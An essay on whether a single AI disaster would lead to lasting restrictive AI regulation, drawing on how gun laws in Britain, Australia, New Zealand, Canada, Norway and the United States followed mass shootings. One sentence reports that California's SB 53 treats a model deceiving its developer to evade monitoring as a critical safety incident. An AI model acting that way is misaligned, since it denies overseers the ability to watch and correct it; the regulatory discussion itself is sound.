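# Whether a single AI disaster would produce durable restrictive regulation

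## What the question asks and why mass shootings bear on it

Whether a single AI disaster would produce durable restrictive regulation is a forecasting question in AI governance, the study of how states and companies control artificial intelligence. If one AI system caused, or very nearly caused, a catastrophe that everyone noticed, would governments pass laws restricting the technology, and would those laws last? The answer affects how much effort to put into regulation now and how much to save for after such an event.

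People debating AI often call such an event a warning shot, meaning an event that reveals a larger danger to come while there is still time to act. Usage varies, and *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of cases from other technologies by the research group AI Impacts, includes one definition that reserves the term for a global catastrophe. Some people expect a warning shot to lead to lasting restriction, in line with AI Impacts' view that policies adopted after such events matter to an industry for decades. Some expect little restriction, and can point to COVID-19, which killed millions and raised suspicions of a laboratory leak, yet had led to no significant new policy on risky virus research by the end of 2023. Others expect a hasty law that restricts the wrong thing.

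### From event to lasting law

For a disaster to end in durable restriction, four things have to happen in order:

1. The event draws attention, so that the dangers of AI move up the agenda of the press and of government.
2. Influential people debate the event as a failure of existing law.
3. A legislature passes a restrictive law.
4. The law survives.

Political scientists call the debate about failure politicisation, and public grief alone does not produce it. Hurka's *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control* (2017), which compares seventeen shootings in Western Europe, counts an event as politicised only when some political actors blame the existing rules and propose a remedy. If every party agrees that a killing was an isolated tragedy that nobody could have prevented, weeks of coverage may pass without any political conflict.

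Any of the four steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so the overall probability is the product of each step's probability given that the previous steps have happened. If a forecaster gave each step an 80 per cent chance on that basis, the overall probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The figures are only an illustration, but they show how someone can be confident about every step and still have no good reason to expect the final outcome.

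### What would count

If the forecast's terms are vague, almost any outcome could confirm it. Here, an AI disaster means a sudden, widely noticed event in which an AI system causes grave harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drafted its own definition in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, it covers serious incidents that disrupt a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. People could easily disagree about whether a given event met that standard.

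A usable minimum for an AI disaster is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. This threshold comes from an early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators dropped it from the final text. An AI-directed attack that cut off a city's electricity and killed 150 people would meet the threshold. A hiring program that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants over ten years would not count as a disaster, however unjust the result, because the harm would not be sudden.

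Events that fall short of a disaster, including near misses, are incidents. Official definitions differ on whether near misses count. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act define incidents by harm that has already occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes harm that nearly occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some events that harm nobody. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

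Restrictive regulation means binding rules that forbid, license or limit the building or release of AI systems. One example is the EU AI Act's ban on certain systems for social scoring, which rate people by their behaviour. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent risk of death or serious injury. This reporting duty is not restrictive, because a developer that files on time may carry on as before. Voluntary pledges don't count either, because they aren't binding.

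A restrictive law is durable if officials still enforce it after its tenth anniversary. A law fails this test if legislators repeal it or let it expire, a court strikes it down, or accumulated exceptions leave little to enforce. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 meets the test because it remains law. Congress adopted it after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, and it phased in double hulls and kept some tankers out of Prince William Sound. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 narrowly fails because Congress gave it a ten-year limit and let it lapse in 2004. No law on advanced AI models is ten years old yet, so any judgment about how durable such laws are is provisional.

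A law passed long after an event may have other causes. Hurka counts only tightening within one year of a shooting. That limit would exclude the Oil Pollution Act, which took about seventeen months, so two years seems fairer to slow legislatures.

### What political scientists expect after a shock

The standard account of the focusing event comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come), that strikes a particular place or community, and that the public and officials learn about at practically the same moment. The word "potential" is needed because some of these events never focus attention on policy.

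Birkland's early work implied that a disaster makes causes clearer and so narrows the argument over remedies. He withdrew that idea in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried weapons through lax checkpoints and broke into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Later legislation dealt with both weaknesses, but the most immediate result was the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal-justice powers, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The official commission of inquiry was set up more than a year after the attacks. Birkland now predicts that an event will produce a burst of rival explanations, few of which will come close to influencing a decision, and that policy may not change at all. By the same reasoning, an AI disaster might well produce a law based more on existing wish lists than on what went wrong.

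John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* appeared in 1984, put more weight on what is already in place when the shock arrives. He described three streams that run more or less separately: problems that people recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning who holds power and what they want. A disaster can open a policy window, a short period in which an advocate with a ready proposal may join the three. If he is right, restriction follows where a worked-out proposal and a willing majority already exist, and elsewhere the window closes without it. According to Hurka, critics have complained that this comes close to the truism that action happens when people see a problem, want something done and have favourable politics. The complaint is fair, but a forecaster can at least check whether the proposals and majorities exist before any disaster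 happens.

An open window may still not be enough to change policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that policy often stays the same even when an issue is on the agenda, and explains this with Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's idea of "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it. A monopoly can also collapse before a well-known disaster. Baumgartner and Jones, whom Birkland cites, found that the civilian nuclear option was practically dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island reactor accident that many people credit with ending the growth of American nuclear power.

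In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public concern about a problem rises and then fades. At first, experts worry while the public ignores the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them very confident that government can fix it. As they gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, they grow discouraged or bored, and the problem gets little attention for a long time. Downs thought the cycle was most likely where a minority suffers from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. So a restriction that has not passed by the time people understand the sacrifices it requires probably never will. He was more hopeful about what does pass during the alarm, writing that new institutions and programmes "almost always persist". But his own example, an anti-poverty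 agency called the Office of Economic Opportunity, did not last. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although some of its programmes outlived both.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. They found peaks in activity, followed by only a partial fall. In five policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports durable restriction less than it seems to, because abolishing an agency also counts as activity and an agency can survive while its rules soften. Their more useful point is that a law may never pass if the public grasps the costs beforehand, but if the public grasps them only afterwards, there is already an agency with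 staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a law creates supporters or enemies who then keep it or undo it.

Veto players are the people or bodies who must agree before a law can change. George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argued that change becomes less likely as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views and more united internally. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, put the United States and Italy among the countries with many veto players and gave Britain and Greece one each. On this theory, Britain could restrict AI quickly after a disaster, but a later majority could undo the restriction just as quickly. The United States would struggle both to pass such a law and to repeal it.

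The conditions that make a law easier to pass therefore also make it easier to repeal. In the United States, though, courts and expiry dates can make a law less durable than this suggests. Tsebelis expects judges to be more active where legislatures have trouble acting, and an active court may strike down a law that Congress could never have agreed to repeal. Because the 1994 weapons ban had an expiry date, its supporters needed a new law to keep it, and its opponents had only to block that law.

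### Why mass shootings

There have been too few AI disasters to provide a base rate (how often an outcome followed comparable past events), so a forecaster has to take one from other kinds of events. Mass shootings are a good source. They are sudden, public and horrifying, and they have happened under many different constitutions. Some governments responded with sweeping restrictions, others did nothing, and some US states loosened their laws. Many of the shootings happened decades ago, long enough to see what happened to the laws that followed.

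The shootings are similar enough for the differences in their outcomes to be informative. Hurka compares only attacks in public places that killed at least two victims and involved a gun that the attacker or someone close to him had acquired legally, so a critic could plausibly blame the law in every case. In September 2001, a licensed gun owner killed 14 people in the regional parliament of Zug, Switzerland. Intense debate followed, but the killings had no direct effect on Swiss gun law. In May 2006, a young man in Antwerp bought a rifle, left the shop and shot dead a woman and a child, and Belgium soon overhauled its gun laws. Belgium acted after far fewer deaths, so the death toll alone does not determine whether a country changes its laws.

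The interests involved are also similar. Gun control burdens gun owners, who tend to be well organised, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else, who often mobilise only after a massacre. Restrictions on building or releasing advanced AI would likewise fall hardest on a small number of companies. One limit of the comparison is that guns are an old and familiar technology, while AI is changing fast.

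A base rate for how often mass shootings change the law has to include the shootings after which nothing happened, so a list of famous massacres is a poor basis for one. Hurka found that earlier European case studies had invariably chosen shootings with political consequences, and a forecaster who relied on them would conclude that shocks nearly always change the law. Measuring whether changes last requires different evidence, because if Parliament tightened a law within a year and largely undid the change in the fifth, the one-year rule would still count it as a change.

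## Countries that passed sweeping gun laws, and what became of those laws

Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada each passed sweeping gun laws after a massacre, but some of those laws have lasted better than others. Britain's handgun ban and Australia's ban on rapid-fire rifles are about thirty years old and still in force. Canada abolished the most expensive part of its 1995 law within seventeen years. New Zealand replaced its Arms Act in 2026, seven years after a massacre led Parliament to tighten it. Norway also passed a gun law after a massacre, but took nearly seven years to do so.

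All five countries acted, so they cannot be used to estimate how often governments act after a disaster. They are more useful to the forecast as evidence of what already existed when a government moved quickly, and of which parts of a law its opponents later removed.

### Britain

On 19 August 1987 Michael Ryan shot dead 16 people in Hungerford, Berkshire, and then killed himself. He owned his guns legally, including a semi-automatic rifle, which reloads itself after each shot. The Home Office had published plans for tighter control in 1973 and shelved them after gun owners protested, so officials already had proposals to work from. Opponents also had little power to block a new law. Britain has no constitutional right to own a gun, the House of Lords can only delay a bill, and Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives had a majority of about a hundred in the Commons. In November 1988, fifteen months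 after the killings, Parliament passed a law that banned most semi-automatic and pump-action rifles and tightened the rules on shotguns. It left pistols alone, although Ryan had fired one.

Thomas Hamilton took four legally owned handguns into Dunblane Primary School in Scotland on 13 March 1996 and killed 16 children and their teacher. A detective had advised in 1991 that Hamilton should lose his firearms certificate, but senior officers let him keep it. Defenders of the existing law could therefore reasonably argue that the police should have applied it properly. Local parents wanted a ban on private handguns, and their Snowdrop campaign collected about 700,000 signatures for one.

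Parliament's path to a handgun ban was less smooth than it now looks. In the summer of 1996, the Conservative majority on the Commons home affairs committee opposed a ban. In October, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the official inquiry, recommended that owners keep their pistols disabled, and suggested banning most pistols only as an alternative. John Major's government went further and announced a ban on all handguns above .22 calibre, a small size common in target shooting. A general election was due by the following spring, and Labour wanted .22 pistols banned too. The first ban became law in February 1997, just under a year after the killings. Labour won the election in May and extended the ban to .22 pistols by the end of November.

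Owners handed in about 162,000 handguns, and the government paid them roughly £90 million. The ban never covered Northern Ireland, and ministers gave special permission for the pistol events at the 2002 Commonwealth Games and the 2012 Olympics, but these exceptions have not led to a general right to own a pistol.

The British handgun ban should have been easy to undo under Tsebelis's theory, but the Conservatives led every government from 2010 to 2024 and left it alone. Besides the power to repeal a law, repeal evidently also requires an organised group that wants it badly, and by 2010 British pistol shooting had been closed down for more than a decade.

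### Australia

Six weeks after Dunblane, on 28 April 1996, Martin Bryant killed 35 people at and around Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania, mostly with semi-automatic rifles. Barry Unsworth, the premier of New South Wales, had predicted after a failed summit in 1987 that gun reform would take a massacre in Tasmania. A national committee on violence had recommended uniform gun laws in 1990, but police ministers had argued over the idea for years without agreeing.

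Australia's constitution leaves gun law largely to the six states, and the two mainland territories make their own, so any of the eight governments could have refused to join a national reform. John Howard, a conservative prime minister who had won a huge majority eight weeks before the attack, controlled gun imports and could threaten a referendum to take power over gun law from the states. Tim Fischer, who led the rural party in Howard's coalition, backed him even though many of the party's voters objected. Twelve days after the shooting, all the governments accepted the National Firearms Agreement. It banned most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and of pump-action shotguns, and it required registration of every gun, a genuine reason for owning one and a 28-day wait before each purchase. The federal government funded compensation through a one-year increase in an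 income levy, and owners surrendered about 650,000 guns.

The core of Australia's 1996 ban has lasted, but some of the surrounding rules have softened, and several states no longer impose the waiting period on people who already own a gun. The agreement also did not limit how many permitted guns one person could own. Australia now has a record four million guns, more than it had at the time of Port Arthur, according to The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026). This total shows how a restriction can stay in force while owners switch to guns that remain legal. It doesn't show that the ban failed, since the ban was aimed at particular types of gun and the population has grown.

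On 14 December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. New South Wales changed its law within days. It capped how many guns a person may own, reclassified some types of gun and cut licence terms from five years to two, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*. The federal parliament met in special session and passed its own laws on 20 January, 37 days after the attack. These provided for a national buyback and tighter background checks, according to Reuters' *Australia passes tougher laws on guns, hate crimes after Bondi shooting* (2026).

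Australia completed the first three steps, from attention to legislation, about as fast as a democracy gets. Putting the law into practice went much worse. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement, *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*, had asked the states to agree on reforms by March and legislate by 1 July. New South Wales, the first state to sign a buyback deal, did so in August. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which includes Canberra, followed on 22 August after winning better terms. The federal share of buyback and administrative costs is 75 per cent in the ACT and half in New South Wales, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026).

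By 4 November, The Point counted only those two as participants. Queensland, Victoria, South Australia and the Northern Territory had declined. Western Australia had already run its own buyback, and Tasmania was pursuing a separate scheme under a bill that passed its lower house by 16 votes to 15. That bill fell well short of what the state had agreed to in January, as The Point's *Tasmania's new firearm legislation falls short of National Cabinet agreement* explains. Queensland's refusal matters most, because it has about as many registered guns as New South Wales, more than 1.1 million each. Its premier, David Crisafulli, objected to the cost and said the priority should be laws against antisemitism. This fits Birkland's prediction about rival explanations well, because the same attack could be blamed on guns or on hatred, and a government that disliked the gun remedy could focus on hatred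 instead.

In 1996, Howard was a conservative restraining his own side, and his government raised the compensation money itself. Albanese, by contrast, leads a Labor government, offered to split the cost of compensation, and got the gun law through the Senate with the Greens' support, as Michael West Media's *Trigger pulled on gun buyback as laws pass parliament* (2026) reported. Rural conservatives opposed the law from the start.

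Opponents of Australia's new gun laws are now trying to repeal them. New England Times' *NSW gun buyback announced amid state and federal repeal push* (2026) described repeal bills in both the federal and New South Wales parliaments, and a petition with more than 71,000 signatures. Crosby (2026) reported in *Gun debate gagged, motion to disallow buyback fails* that a motion to scrap the state's buyback failed in September after the government side cut the debate short. A second federal repeal bill was introduced the same month. According to a summary by OPAX, a site that tracks Australian bills, it would end the buyback and restore the old import rules but keep the expanded background checks. In November, a survivor of the attack was still defending the restrictions at a public hearing, according to The Queenslander's *'Something has failed'* (2026).

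New South Wales opened its buyback on 2 November. The state estimates that the new limits and reclassifications affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24 per cent of those registered there, and some 50,000 licence holders. Before the buyback opened, owners had booked appointments to surrender 2,430 guns, under one per cent of that estimate, though such an early count is a poor guide to the final total.

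### New Zealand

New Zealand moved even faster in 2019 and faced fewer obstacles. On 15 March a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, broadcasting part of the attack live, and killed 51 people. A retired judge, Sir Thomas Thorp, had already recommended universal registration and far tighter control of military-style semi-automatics in a 1997 review of the law, but governments had mostly not acted on it. New Zealand's Parliament has a single chamber, and no court can strike down its laws. Jacinda Ardern's coalition depended on New Zealand First, a party with many rural voters and the most likely obstacle, but it supported the ban, as did the main opposition party. On 10 April, 26 days after the attack, Parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic guns, along with large magazines and the parts to assemble such weapons.

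Owners handed in about 56,000 banned guns by the end of the year. Nobody knew what share of the total this was, because New Zealand had no general gun register and official estimates of the number of banned guns ranged from about 56,000 to more than 170,000. A 2020 law, passed this time over the main opposition party's objections, created a register, which opened in 2023.

Christchurch was one of five mass shootings in New Zealand in about fifty years, and the only one that led to substantial restrictive legislation. After the killing of 13 people at Aramoana in 1990, for example, Parliament put extra conditions on military-style semi-automatics but left them on sale. Several features set Christchurch apart:

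- It was the deadliest of the five.
- The killer had terrorist motives and planned the attack at length.
- He used military-style semi-automatic guns.
- He sought attention on social media.
- He had no previous relationship with his victims.

These features may have made people far from the scene feel that they could have been the victims. That would explain why a family killing or a neighbourhood dispute, however bloody, moves policy less. But five cases with one success can't show which of the differences mattered, since Christchurch had all of them. The comparison also leaves out politics. Under a different government, a large and plainly malicious attack might have ended in another shelved review.

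The backlash against New Zealand's post-Christchurch gun laws took about seven years to become law. Nicole McKee, a former spokeswoman for licensed gun owners, entered Parliament in 2020 for the small ACT party and later became the minister in charge of gun law. When the Arms Bill passed on 29 July 2026, she said she had come to Parliament to replace the Arms Act 1983 completely (New Zealand Government, *Better firearm laws locked and loaded*, 2026). She complained that the previous government had rushed the post-Christchurch laws, barely consulted anyone and treated licensed owners "as villains" (New Zealand Government, *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill*, 2026). Her complaint has some merit. Parliament spent under a month on the 2019 ban, while the 2026 bill spent six months in committee, where thousands of owners made submissions.

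The rewrite changed less than its origins suggest. Ministers kept the ban on most semi-automatics when they announced the reform in November 2025, although ACT wanted looser rules. The register also remains, with limits on what officials may record in it. Most of the Act took effect on 23 September 2026, and gang members can no longer hold a licence. The largest change is that licensing has moved from an arm of the police to a separate regulator. McKee said in the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) that the regulator should treat licensed owners fairly and recognise them "as the customer". The move should give police more time for crime, and owners may well comply more readily with a regulator they trust. But an agency that regards the people it licenses as customers could also become slow to refuse them, which could weaken restrictions without a vote in Parliament.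 It is too early to tell which will happen.

### Canada

Canada has the longest and most complicated record of the five. On 6 December 1989 a man with a legally owned Ruger Mini-14 rifle killed 14 women at the École Polytechnique, an engineering school in Montreal. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Gun Control in Canada* notes that campaign groups founded because of the massacre are still active. In 1991 Parliament tightened the purchase permit and restricted large magazines and many semi-automatics. In 1995 a Liberal majority passed the Firearms Act, which required a licence for every owner and registration of every gun, including ordinary hunting rifles and shotguns. Three of the four opposition parties voted against it. Alberta and other provinces challenged it in court, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 2000.

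Owners could keep their hunting rifles but had to register them. Opponents were able to remove this part of the law, even though registration sounds like a smaller imposition than Britain's or Australia's bans.

Cost was the main reason, or at least the best argument. In 1995 the Department of Justice told Parliament that the programme would cost $119 million to set up and bring in $117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers to pay about $2 million. By 2000 the department expected spending to reach at least $1 billion by 2004–05, according to a later committee report of the House of Commons of Canada. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002) criticised the department for not giving Parliament enough information to scrutinise the increase. The net cost had reached $946 million by March 2005, according to the Office's *Canadian Firearms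 Program* (2006). The same audit found that the agency running the register had never assessed the quality of its data and did not know how many records were incomplete. A replacement computer system was expected to cost at least $90 million, partly because work on it had begun before the legislation and regulations were in place.

In 2004 the Liberals tried to save the register by dropping the fees for registering a gun and capping spending on registration at $25 million a year. These changes removed many of the practical objections, but by then people associated the register with the billion-dollar figure.

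Repeal still took years. Stephen Harper's Conservatives introduced a bill within months of taking office in 2006, but they governed without a majority. The Government of Canada's *Canada's new Government fulfills commitment to abolish the long-gun registry* (2006) said that licences, background checks and safety courses would stay. Another attempt, in 2010, failed in the Commons by two votes. Harper won a majority in May 2011, and the register for ordinary rifles and shotguns ended on 5 April 2012. Officials destroyed the records of about six million guns, so a later government could not simply restore the system. Quebec went to court for its share of the data, lost, and set up its own register in 2018. Licensing and the older registration of handguns and other restricted weapons continued, as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Registration of Firearms (individuals)* (2015) explained.

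The Liberals returned to bans in 2020. Over a weekend in April, a gunman killed 22 people in rural Nova Scotia, and on 1 May the cabinet prohibited more than 1,500 models by order, without a vote in Parliament. It could act in under two weeks because the party had promised such a ban at the 2019 election. The list included the Mini-14, the rifle used in the Montreal shooting more than thirty years earlier. The ban was poorly matched to the Nova Scotia attack, since the killer had no licence and had smuggled most of his guns from the United States. The government later froze handgun sales, and further orders in 2024 and 2025 took the list past 2,500 models.

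Canada's ban is, on paper, one of the broadest among rich democracies, but it has barely taken effect for people who already owned the guns. An amnesty has protected them from prosecution since 2020. After several extensions, it now runs until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the ban, and the Yukon Government (2026) does not expect that ruling before mid-2027. Two lower courts upheld the ban. Otis (2026) reported in *Opponents of assault-style firearm ban reach 'end of the line'* that opponents argued at the final hearing, in November 2026, that a matter of this size belongs in legislation rather than a cabinet order. Using an order let the government act within days, but it also gave challengers an argument they wouldn't have had against an Act of Parliament, and a future cabinet could withdraw the order without Parliament's approval.

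The buyback for individual owners opened in January 2026 and stopped taking declarations on 31 March. In that time, 37,869 owners declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). Officials had budgeted for 136,000 (Taylor, 2026, *67,000 firearms declared under Liberals' 'buy back' program*). Gun-control groups cite the shortfall in a critical report card on the government (Bronskill, 2026, *Gun control advocacy groups say Carney Liberals haven't fulfilled firearm commitments*). By the end of September the government had recorded $58.4 million in payments to individuals, according to federal disclosure records cited in Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*. In late October the public safety minister confirmed that the programme was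 nearing its end.

It is hard to say whether 67,000 is half of the banned guns or a fifth, because many of them had been unrestricted rifles, and Canada destroyed its records of those in 2012 after repealing the requirement to register them. That repeal made the later ban harder to enforce.

### Norway

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then 69 more, most of them teenagers, at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. No other attack in this section killed as many people. On the island he used a pistol and a Mini-14 rifle. He had bought both legally, which gave critics of Norway's gun law an obvious argument.

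Norway's gun laws changed very little for years after the July 2011 attack on Utøya. The national debate was mainly about right-wing extremism and the police, who had taken far too long to reach the island. An official commission recommended tighter control of semi-automatics in August 2012, but parliament didn't pass a new Firearms Act banning many semi-automatic rifles until April 2018. The act took effect in June 2021, almost ten years after the attack, and approved semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal.

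The attack counts as having changed nothing under both Hurka's one-year rule and the two-year limit used here. That seems a little too strict, since politicians openly connected the ban with Utøya. But the European Union had tightened its firearms directive in 2017, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, and Norway applies that directive as a member of the Schengen border-free area, so it might well have ended up with similar rules anyway. The attack killed 77 people but led to no quick law because most people were debating a failure other than the gun laws.

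### Why some parts last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American economic and social reforms, though not gun laws, after they passed. He argued that passing a law settles much less than people suppose, because the groups that lost can regroup once the public stops paying attention. In his account, a reform lasts if it breaks up the old coalition and leads other people to make investments that depend on the new rules.

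Patashnik's best-known example of a lasting reform is airline deregulation. Congress freed fares and routes in 1978 and then abolished the agency that had controlled them. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, new carriers entered the market, and soon hardly anyone was left who could restore the old system or would gain from it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but the loopholes gradually returned because the same congressional committees could still grant tax breaks and the same lobbies could still ask for them. In 2013, Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer added that supportive feedback can fail to appear when a law is poorly designed or badly timed.

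Applied to guns, this explains a good deal. British police and Australian officials destroyed the weapons that owners surrendered, so a repeal would not have restored anything. Someone would have had to import and buy a new stock. Owners had cheques in their hands, and while many thought the price unfair, a person who has been paid has a weaker claim than one who has been robbed. Dealers and clubs closed or moved to permitted guns, and after a few years few businesses depended on the banned ones. The opponents' losses were large, but they came once. (The US assault weapons ban of 1994 did the reverse and let owners keep the guns they already had.)

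Canadian gun owners had to deal with the long-gun register whenever they bought or sold a rifle, taxpayers paid for it each year, and every audit gave its opponents new grounds for criticism. Supporters of abolition also got an immediate benefit, because the paperwork stopped the next day. The register mostly benefited the police, who used it for searches that ordinary voters never saw.

New agencies have a mixed record of protecting gun laws. Canada made its Firearms Centre a separate department in 2003, but that didn't save the register. New Zealand's new regulator may end up defending gun owners as much as the rules. An agency helps protect a law when the people it deals with every day want the agency to exist, and gun owners rarely want a licensing office.

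Gun registers can last, though. Canadians have had to register handguns since 1934, and no government has abolished that requirement. Harper also kept licensing, even though it too costs money every year. The long-gun register was different because it both covered a huge number of law-abiding users and went far over budget after voters were promised it would cost almost nothing. New South Wales may be taking a similar risk by making owners renew their licences every two years instead of every five, although it has budgeted for the work. The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* mentions $42.8 million for its registry over ten years.

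The bans that lasted, in Britain, in Australia in 1996 and in New Zealand in 2019, also had support from both main parties when they passed, whereas Canada's 1995 register and New Zealand's 2020 register did not. These cases therefore cannot rule out that cross-party agreement protected the bans and that destroying the guns mattered little. Canada's 2020 ban and the Australian laws of 2026 should help to separate the two explanations, because both pair a buyback with determined opposition from conservatives. If they are still in force in the mid-2030s, Patashnik's account will look stronger. I suspect that agreement between the parties matters more in the first few years, when repeal is a real possibility, and that the removal of the guns matters more after that.

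The table counts from the year in which each measure passed, or in which the cabinet ordered it.

| Measure | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, semi-automatic rifle ban (1988) | In force | In force | In force |
| Britain, handgun ban (1997) | In force | In force | In force |
| Australia, ban on semi-automatics and pump-action shotguns (1996) | In force | In force | In force |
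| Australia, 28-day wait before every purchase (1996) | In force | In force | Gone in several states for existing owners |
| Canada, licences for all owners (1995) | Being phased in | In force | In force |
| Canada, register of ordinary rifles and shotguns (1995) | Being phased in | In force, with fees dropped and spending capped | Abolished in 2012, except for Quebec's own register |
| Norway, ban on many semi-automatic rifles (2018) | In force since 2021 | Due 2028 | Due 2043 |
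| New Zealand, semi-automatic ban (2019) | In force | Due 2029 | Due 2044 |
| New Zealand, register of all guns (2020) | In force | Due 2030 | Due 2045 |
| Canada, ban on assault-style guns (2020) | Sales stopped, but existing owners under amnesty | Due 2030 | Due 2045 |

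## Laws passed in the United States after mass shootings

The United States has had far more mass shootings than any country in the previous section. Its fifty state legislatures make most American gun law, while Congress sets only a minimum, so researchers can compare states where a shooting happened with states where none did.

After a mass shooting, state legislatures have on average proposed many more gun laws but have not passed noticeably more restrictive laws than usual. Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws that loosened gun rules. Congress has rarely passed gun laws in response, and those it has passed have been narrow. Florida is a notable exception, because its Republican legislature restricted guns within a month of a massacre.

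### What state legislatures did

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers the 20,409 gun bills introduced in all fifty states from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It defines a mass shooting as one that killed at least four people, at least three of them neither relatives nor partners of the killer, and had no connection with gangs, drugs or other crime. These shootings caused about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths.

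The authors used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the number of gun bills in states that had a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. This accounts for nationwide rises and falls in the number of bills, which a simple before-and-after count would not. Suppose a state goes from 20 gun bills to 26 in the year after a shooting, a rise of 30 per cent, while bills elsewhere rise by 15 per cent. The estimated effect of the shooting is 1.30 divided by 1.15, a rise of about 13 per cent.

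In the full model, the expected number of bills in state *s* and year *t* is

exp(α_s + λ_t + δ_s·t + β·Shooting_s,t−1 + γ·X_s,t)

Here α_s stands for the state's lasting characteristics, λ_t for anything that affected the whole country that year, and δ_s·t for a gradual trend within the state. X covers other influences, such as unemployment and which party controls the legislature. β is the effect of a shooting in the previous year. For bills, the estimate of β is 0.143, which means a rise of 15 per cent, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state.

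This measures cause and effect only if the timing of shootings is unrelated to what legislatures were already going to do. Of 32 economic, social and political variables tested, only unemployment predicted a shooting. When imaginary shootings were assigned to states at random, a thousand times over, they showed no effect.

Each additional death in a mass shooting led to about 2.3 per cent more bills. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Attention probably explains much of the gap, since an extra hour of gun coverage on the evening news was associated with 13 per cent more bills. But the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so the data can't fully separate the effect of deaths from the effect of coverage.

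Eight hired readers judged whether the laws tightened or loosened gun restrictions, using summaries and without knowing the state, the year or the party in power. The table gives the estimated change in the year after a shooting. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

| Party controlling the legislature | Bills introduced | All gun laws passed | Laws loosening the rules | Laws tightening the rules |
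|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | +48% | +32% | +115% | (0%) |
| Democratic | (+11%) | (+7%) | (−22%) | (+1%) |

The version later published in a journal puts the rise in loosening laws at 120 per cent, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*. Either way, the increase is from a low base, since the average state passed a law that clearly loosened the rules only about once every four years. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error running from about a third more such laws to almost four times as many.

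### What the missing effect on strict laws can mean

The estimates in the last column are too imprecise to show that shootings never lead to stricter laws. Under Democratic legislatures, the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from 24 per cent fewer tightening laws to 33 per cent more. States passed an average of 0.7 tightening laws a year, so a 33 per cent increase would mean roughly one extra law every four years. The study could have missed an effect of that size, which would matter to the people living under the law.

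Part of the imprecision comes from the coding. Two people read each summary and agreed on its category only 52 per cent of the time. After the disputed, neutral and unclear laws were excluded, 37 per cent of the total remained for judging direction.

A count of laws also treats them all as equal. In April 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, Connecticut passed a law that banned more than a hundred additional gun models, restricted large magazines and required background checks for all sales. A law like that counts the same in the data as one that raises the penalty for a single offence.

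The model also leaves out national reactions, because λ_t absorbs them. In January 2013, a month after the Sandy Hook shooting in Connecticut, New York passed one of the country's strictest gun laws. The model treats New York that year as a state without a shooting, so its new law makes Connecticut's response look smaller by comparison. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the total effect for this reason.

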